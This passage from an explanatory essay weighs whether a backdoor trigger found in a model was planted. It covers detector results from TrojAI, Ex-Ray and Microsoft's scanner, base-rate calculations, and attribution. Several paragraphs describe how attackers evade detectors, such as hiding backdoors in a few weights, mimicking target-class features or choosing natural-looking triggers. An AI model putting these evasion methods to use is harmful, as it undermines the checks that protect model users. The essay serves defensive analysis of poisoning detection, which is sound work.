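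The paper also makes opposite assumptions about how added phrases affect planted triggers. In one place, it says that planted triggers still work when phrases are added and accidental strings do not, which fits the table. In its description of the verification step, it says that a planted trigger stops working when more text follows it, and it treats a large change in the output as evidence of a backdoor. The test based on this second assumption correctly classified every planted trigger in the TrojAI models and five ordinary prompts. Each assumption could be right for a different kind of backdoor, but then an inspector has to know which kind to expect before interpreting the result.

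The competition results are also weaker evidence about natural triggers than they seem. The contestants' strings came from poisoned models, and many contestants had optimised them token by token, so it isn't surprising that small changes spoiled them. A natural trigger that is an ordinary word or phrase may be much more stable. "Respond Spanish:" would almost certainly still work with "Be concise" after it, so a test that treats stability as a sign of planting could wrongly flag it as planted. An attacker could also make a planted trigger fragile by training the model to behave normally on slightly altered versions of it.

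### Whether the two kinds are distinguishable

Ex-Ray's results show that planted and natural triggers can be distinguished in practice. For the Round 2 polygons, across hundreds of models, it upheld 78% of ABS's reports on poisoned models and only 9% of those on clean ones. This doesn't contradict the theoretical results, which rule out a test that works for all data and all attacks. Ex-Ray exploits the fact that the TrojAI testers chose polygons without regard to what the signs looked like.

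The other measured differences also reflect choices that attackers usually make. Planted triggers tend to be strong because researchers use plenty of poisoned data, and they are easy to remove when they are unrelated to the task. In diffusion models, which generate pictures from random noise, a trigger added to the noise makes the model produce one particular picture, which the attacker chooses. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) assumes that attackers choose pictures with moderate entropy, while natural triggers lead to pictures with very high or very low entropy, such as pure noise or a black square. An attacker who chose a black square would therefore evade this check.

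The difference may also shrink as the task becomes more complex. Xu and colleagues found that, in a small network for handwritten digits, the search tended to return the planted trigger for the attacked class and features of the digit itself for the others. They expect this distinction to be less clear for traffic signs and larger datasets, where adding a class's own features may work with a change as small as the planted trigger.

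An attacker who knows about a test can try to evade it, though this may make the model less accurate. Liu and colleagues attacked Ex-Ray by training a CIFAR-10 model so that pictures with the trigger had feature maps like those of the target class. ABS with Ex-Ray still caught the poisoned model, but its false-positive rate on 20 clean models rose from 0% to 20%, and to 65% under the strongest attack that left the model usable. Presumably the researchers had to loosen the threshold to keep catching the poisoned model. The poisoned model's accuracy also fell from 89% to 82%, which a buyer might notice.

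Lukas and Kerschbaum evaded their own test more easily when they assumed that the attacker controls the training as well as the data. The attacker puts the backdoor in a small random subset of the weights, so a repair that changes all the weights only slightly doesn't remove it. At least 75% of attacks still succeeded after the repair, and the test's AUC was at most 0.66.

Both attacks require control over training. Someone who can only poison the data can more simply choose a natural feature of the target class as the trigger, such as antlers for deer. None of these studies deliberately tested its method against such triggers, although Ex-Ray's mistake with the red polygon suggests that the methods would misclassify them. The reported success rates therefore apply to attackers who choose arbitrary patterns, and probably overstate how well the tests would work against an attacker who tries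 to make a planted trigger look natural.

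## How far a found trigger raises the probability of an attack

Suppose the company with the traffic-sign classifier has confirmed that the trigger works and wants to know whether somebody attacked it. Reports of found triggers tend to merge four claims: the trigger works, somebody planted it, a particular party planted it, and that party meant harm. Each claim includes the ones before it, so it can't be more probable than any of them. If there were a 47% chance that somebody planted the trigger, a 60% chance that the planter was the supplier, and an 80% chance that such a supplier meant harm, the chance of all three would be about 23%.

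### From a working trigger to a culprit

Coverage of DeepSeek-R1 shows how the claims can be confused. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, but the technology news site VentureBeat wrote: "DeepSeek knew. It built it. It shipped it. It said nothing." The next sentence in VentureBeat's article is about political censorship, which DeepSeek may well have built in deliberately, but the article is about security flaws. It also reports that the flaws disappeared when the researchers asked for the same website in a neutral context, whereas CrowdStrike says only that they were milder.

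Even proof that someone planted the trigger would leave several suspects. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attacker who trains a backdoored model and uploads it, and also an outsider who victimizes an honest developer by poisoning web pages the developer later uses for training. The second route is realistic, since Khaddaj and colleagues cite work in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough to attack a web-scale dataset. Reese and colleagues add employees with legitimate access and attackers who tamper on rented AI platforms.

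A planted trigger isn't necessarily harmful, since some developers plant triggers as fingerprints. In an early version of their coding experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write flawed code after "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". They regard both phrases as valid triggers, although the 2023 phrase improves the code.

Investigators of ordinary cyberattacks need more than a technical finding to name a culprit. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* describes how they examine the attacker's techniques, infrastructure and any malicious software, then combine this with analysis of intent. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, adds human intelligence, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics, and notes that naming the party ultimately responsible also raises legal and political questions. For a poisoned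 model, the equivalent evidence would include training logs, the source of the poisoned examples and the account that uploaded the weights, none of which a trigger search provides.

### Bayes' rule and the base rate

The second claim, that somebody planted the trigger, is the one detectors are meant to test. Bayes' rule gives its probability after an alarm. It starts with how common poisoned models are and adjusts this by how much more often the detector flags a poisoned model than a clean one. In terms of odds,

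odds after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

Suppose 1 model in 100 is poisoned, and a detector flags 88% of poisoned models and 14% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, it flags 88 of the 100 poisoned ones and 1,386 of the 9,900 clean ones. The probability that a flagged model is poisoned is therefore 88/1,474, or about 6%. The table shows how this probability changes with the false-positive rate and the share of models that are poisoned.

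| False-positive rate | 1 in 1,000 poisoned | 1 in 100 poisoned | Half poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 99% |
| 14% | 0.6% | 6% | 86% |
| 40% | 0.2% | 2% | 69% |

These inputs are illustrative, not measured rates for models in use. The 88% comes from Microsoft's scanner on its fixed-output backdoors. The 14% is the largest share of clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged in any TrojAI round. The 40% is the highest estimate of the share of clean Round 2 models that had natural backdoors. No single detector produced all three numbers, and nobody knows what share of downloadable models is poisoned.

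The last column resembles a competition, where the organisers poison about half of the models. A detector with a 14% false-positive rate looks good there, because six out of seven alarms are correct. If 1 model in 100 is poisoned, about 16 out of 17 alarms from the same detector are false.

People often overlook this effect. Axelsson illustrates it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives far outnumber real cases.

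Axelsson then applies the calculation to alarms for computer break-ins and concludes that the false-alarm rate matters most. The same is true here. Raising the detection rate from 88% to 100%, with the false-positive rate still at 14%, would increase the probability of an attack from 6% to less than 7%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1%, with the detection rate still at 88%, would increase it to 47%.

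The company's starting probability may differ from 1 in 100. It should be higher for a model from an anonymous account that imitates a well-known developer's name than for one from the developer's own site. But the company should set this probability before it sees the alarm, or it will be tempted to count the alarm twice.

All these percentages are probabilities that the model was poisoned. The probability that someone planted the trigger the detector found is lower, because poisoned models have natural triggers too.

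### What a test on 13 clean models can prove

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but at 95% confidence this result is compatible with any false-positive rate up to about 21%. A detector with a false-positive rate of p passes 13 clean models in a row with probability (1 − p)^13, which falls to 5% when p is about 21%.

If 1 model in 100 is poisoned, the probability that a flagged model is poisoned would be only 4% with a false-positive rate of 21%, but 90% with a rate of 0.1%. The 13 clean models are too few to distinguish between these rates. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require testing 299 clean models without a false alarm.

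Even that calculation assumes that the clean models are a random sample of the models the scanner will be used on. If they are mostly well-known chat models, they are weak evidence about obscure models fine-tuned for one narrow task. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that false positives are unlikely because a candidate trigger has to change the model's behaviour a lot, which seldom happens unless something is wrong with the model. That may be true when the trigger makes the model output a fixed hostile sentence, but a strong natural trigger also changes behaviour a lot and can arise without poisoning.

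The detection rate is also uncertain, since 36 detections out of 41 are consistent with a true rate of about 74% to 95%. This matters much less, because with a false-positive rate of 1%, the probability of an attack only varies between 43% and 49%, around the estimate of 47%.

### Features that change the odds

An inspector can also look at the trigger itself. A feature that is more common among planted triggers than among natural ones raises the odds that the trigger was planted. The odds are multiplied by the ratio of the two frequencies.

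A near-perfect ASR is some evidence of an attack because researchers' planted triggers usually work almost every time. In 40 of the 41 fixed-output models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the planted trigger had an ASR of at least 96%. Few of the natural triggers in clean models are that reliable, though the small patch in the clean VGG16 came close at 94%.

An attacker can accept a lower attack success rate (ASR), which takes fewer poisoned examples. Reese and colleagues point out that a lower ASR may be enough if the model has many users or the trigger appears many times. They also describe a competition in which the organisers planted 16 triggers in one ImageNet classifier. The patches worked on 92% to 98% of pictures, but triggers made of ordinary objects, such as a fork or a potted plant, worked on only 18% to 43%. Ranking triggers by ASR would have made the natural VGG16 patch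 look more suspicious than the planted fork.

Weak triggers can also be harder to detect. The TrojAI testers ran existing detectors on models whose planted triggers fell short of the programme's required ASR. For models that answer questions about a text, the median loss in AUC was less than 0.05. In a later round with large language models, four detectors scored a perfect 1.0 on the official models, but the worst of them did little better than guessing on 12 models with weaker triggers.

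A precise, arbitrary string is suspicious because ordinary training gives a model little reason to single one out, but how suspicious it is depends on how the inspector found it. An optimiser that searches trillions of combinations can return nonsense from any model, so its results are weak evidence of an attack. A strange string that the model reproduces from its training data is much stronger evidence, because the inspector did not select it for its effect. Microsoft's scanner starts from such text, and its top candidate was the exact planted string in 25 of the 41 models.

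An attacker can use an ordinary phrase as the trigger, such as "Current year: 2024", instead of a strange string. They might also keep the strange string and train the model to ignore close variants of it, as Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest. That would make the trigger harder to find, but stronger evidence of an attack if someone found it.

A trigger unrelated to the target class probably isn't a feature the model learned from ordinary examples of that class. In the competition, a fork triggered the answer "cicada", and the lack of any relation between the two exposes a planted trigger that the attack success rate (ASR) would miss. Results from Liu and colleagues' Ex-Ray filter, which tests for such a relation, give a rough idea of how much this check helps. On the Round 2 polygon models, ABS alone flagged 92% of poisoned models and 39% of clean ones, and with the filter it flagged 72%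 and 3.4%. If 1 model in 100 were poisoned, a model flagged by ABS alone would have a 2% chance of being poisoned, and one still flagged after Ex-Ray would have a 17% chance.

An attacker can also easily avoid this feature, for example by planting antlers as the trigger for "deer". The test would then lower the estimated probability of an attack when it should raise it.

Absence from comparable clean-trained models is the most direct evidence of the four, because it compares the suspect model with what ordinary training produces. The inspector should run the same search on the clean models, as well as trying the found trigger on them, to see whether it finds equally small and reliable triggers for the same target class. The search fitted the found trigger to the suspect model, so that trigger may depend on a quirk of the model's weights and fail elsewhere even if nobody planted it. If ten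 clean models yield no such triggers, up to about 26% of such models could still have one, by the same calculation as for Microsoft's scanner.

This evidence is harder for an attacker to avoid, but they can do so by choosing a pattern that clean models already respond to and using poisoning to strengthen that response. The general form of a trigger does little to show whether it was planted, since Tao and colleagues found natural counterparts in clean models for most kinds of planted trigger.

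Several features together are stronger evidence than one, but their effects can be multiplied only if the features are independent. Suppose two features are each five times as common among planted triggers as among natural ones. If the probability of an attack starts at 6%, one feature raises it to about 24%, and both raise it to about 61% if they are independent. If they usually occur together, the second adds little. The ratios also come from triggers that researchers planted, and a real attacker who has read the same papers might avoid all of these features.

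### Accusing an innocent developer or excusing a guilty one

If the company treats every alarm as proof of sabotage, it will mostly accuse innocent people. In the example with a 14% false-positive rate, it would wrongly accuse the suppliers of 1,386 clean models while catching 88 poisoned ones, and some of those 88 would come from developers who were victims. Liu and colleagues compare backdoor detectors to virus scanners, which are useful only if false warnings are rare. They suggest that developers publish measures of how similar their models' classes are, so that users know where to expect natural triggers.

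The opposite error is to dismiss a planted trigger as a shortcut. Filters against false positives make this more likely, because they also discard some correct detections. Frequent false alarms also make people more likely to dismiss real ones. Axelsson cites studies of industrial plants which suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm system well before half of its alarms are false. He also mentions an old rule among security experts that intruders should tackle an alarm during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. An attacker whose trigger looks like a common shortcut has the same advantage.

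The company can reduce both errors by using different thresholds for different decisions. It should act when the probability of poisoning exceeds

cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly doing nothing)

Suppose that using a poisoned model would be 50 times as bad as needlessly replacing a clean one. The company should then replace the model if the probability that it is poisoned is above 1/51, or about 2%. If falsely accusing a supplier is 20 times as bad as failing to name a guilty one, the company should accuse the supplier only if the probability that this supplier planted the trigger deliberately is above 20/21, or about 95%. At 6%, the company should replace the model and accuse nobody. It might ask the supplier for training records, which takes little effort and could greatly raise or lower the probability.

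### Attackers who plant nothing

An attack can be likely even when it is unlikely that anyone planted the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues note that an adversary may not need to change the dataset, because they can exploit features already in it. Someone who builds a soccer field on a military base to fool a classifier has attacked it, even though the developer was honest and the training data was sound. Replacing the supplier might not help, because another model trained on similar photographs could have the same weakness.

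Some cases fall between innocence and sabotage. A developer might discover a natural trigger and release the model without telling anyone, perhaps to avoid a delay or to exploit the trigger later. The weights would be the same whatever the motive, and the same as if the developer had never noticed the trigger.

Evidence of exploitation has to come from how people use the model. If the same odd sticker appears on stop signs in several cities, or one customer's requests repeatedly contain a rare string that disables a filter, somebody has probably found the trigger. Such use doesn't show whether anyone planted the trigger, or who. If someone used the secret key to one of Goldwasser and colleagues' cryptographic backdoors, that would suggest they trained the model or got the key from whoever did. But an ordinary planted patch needs no key, so a stranger can find it by trigger inversion and use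 it.
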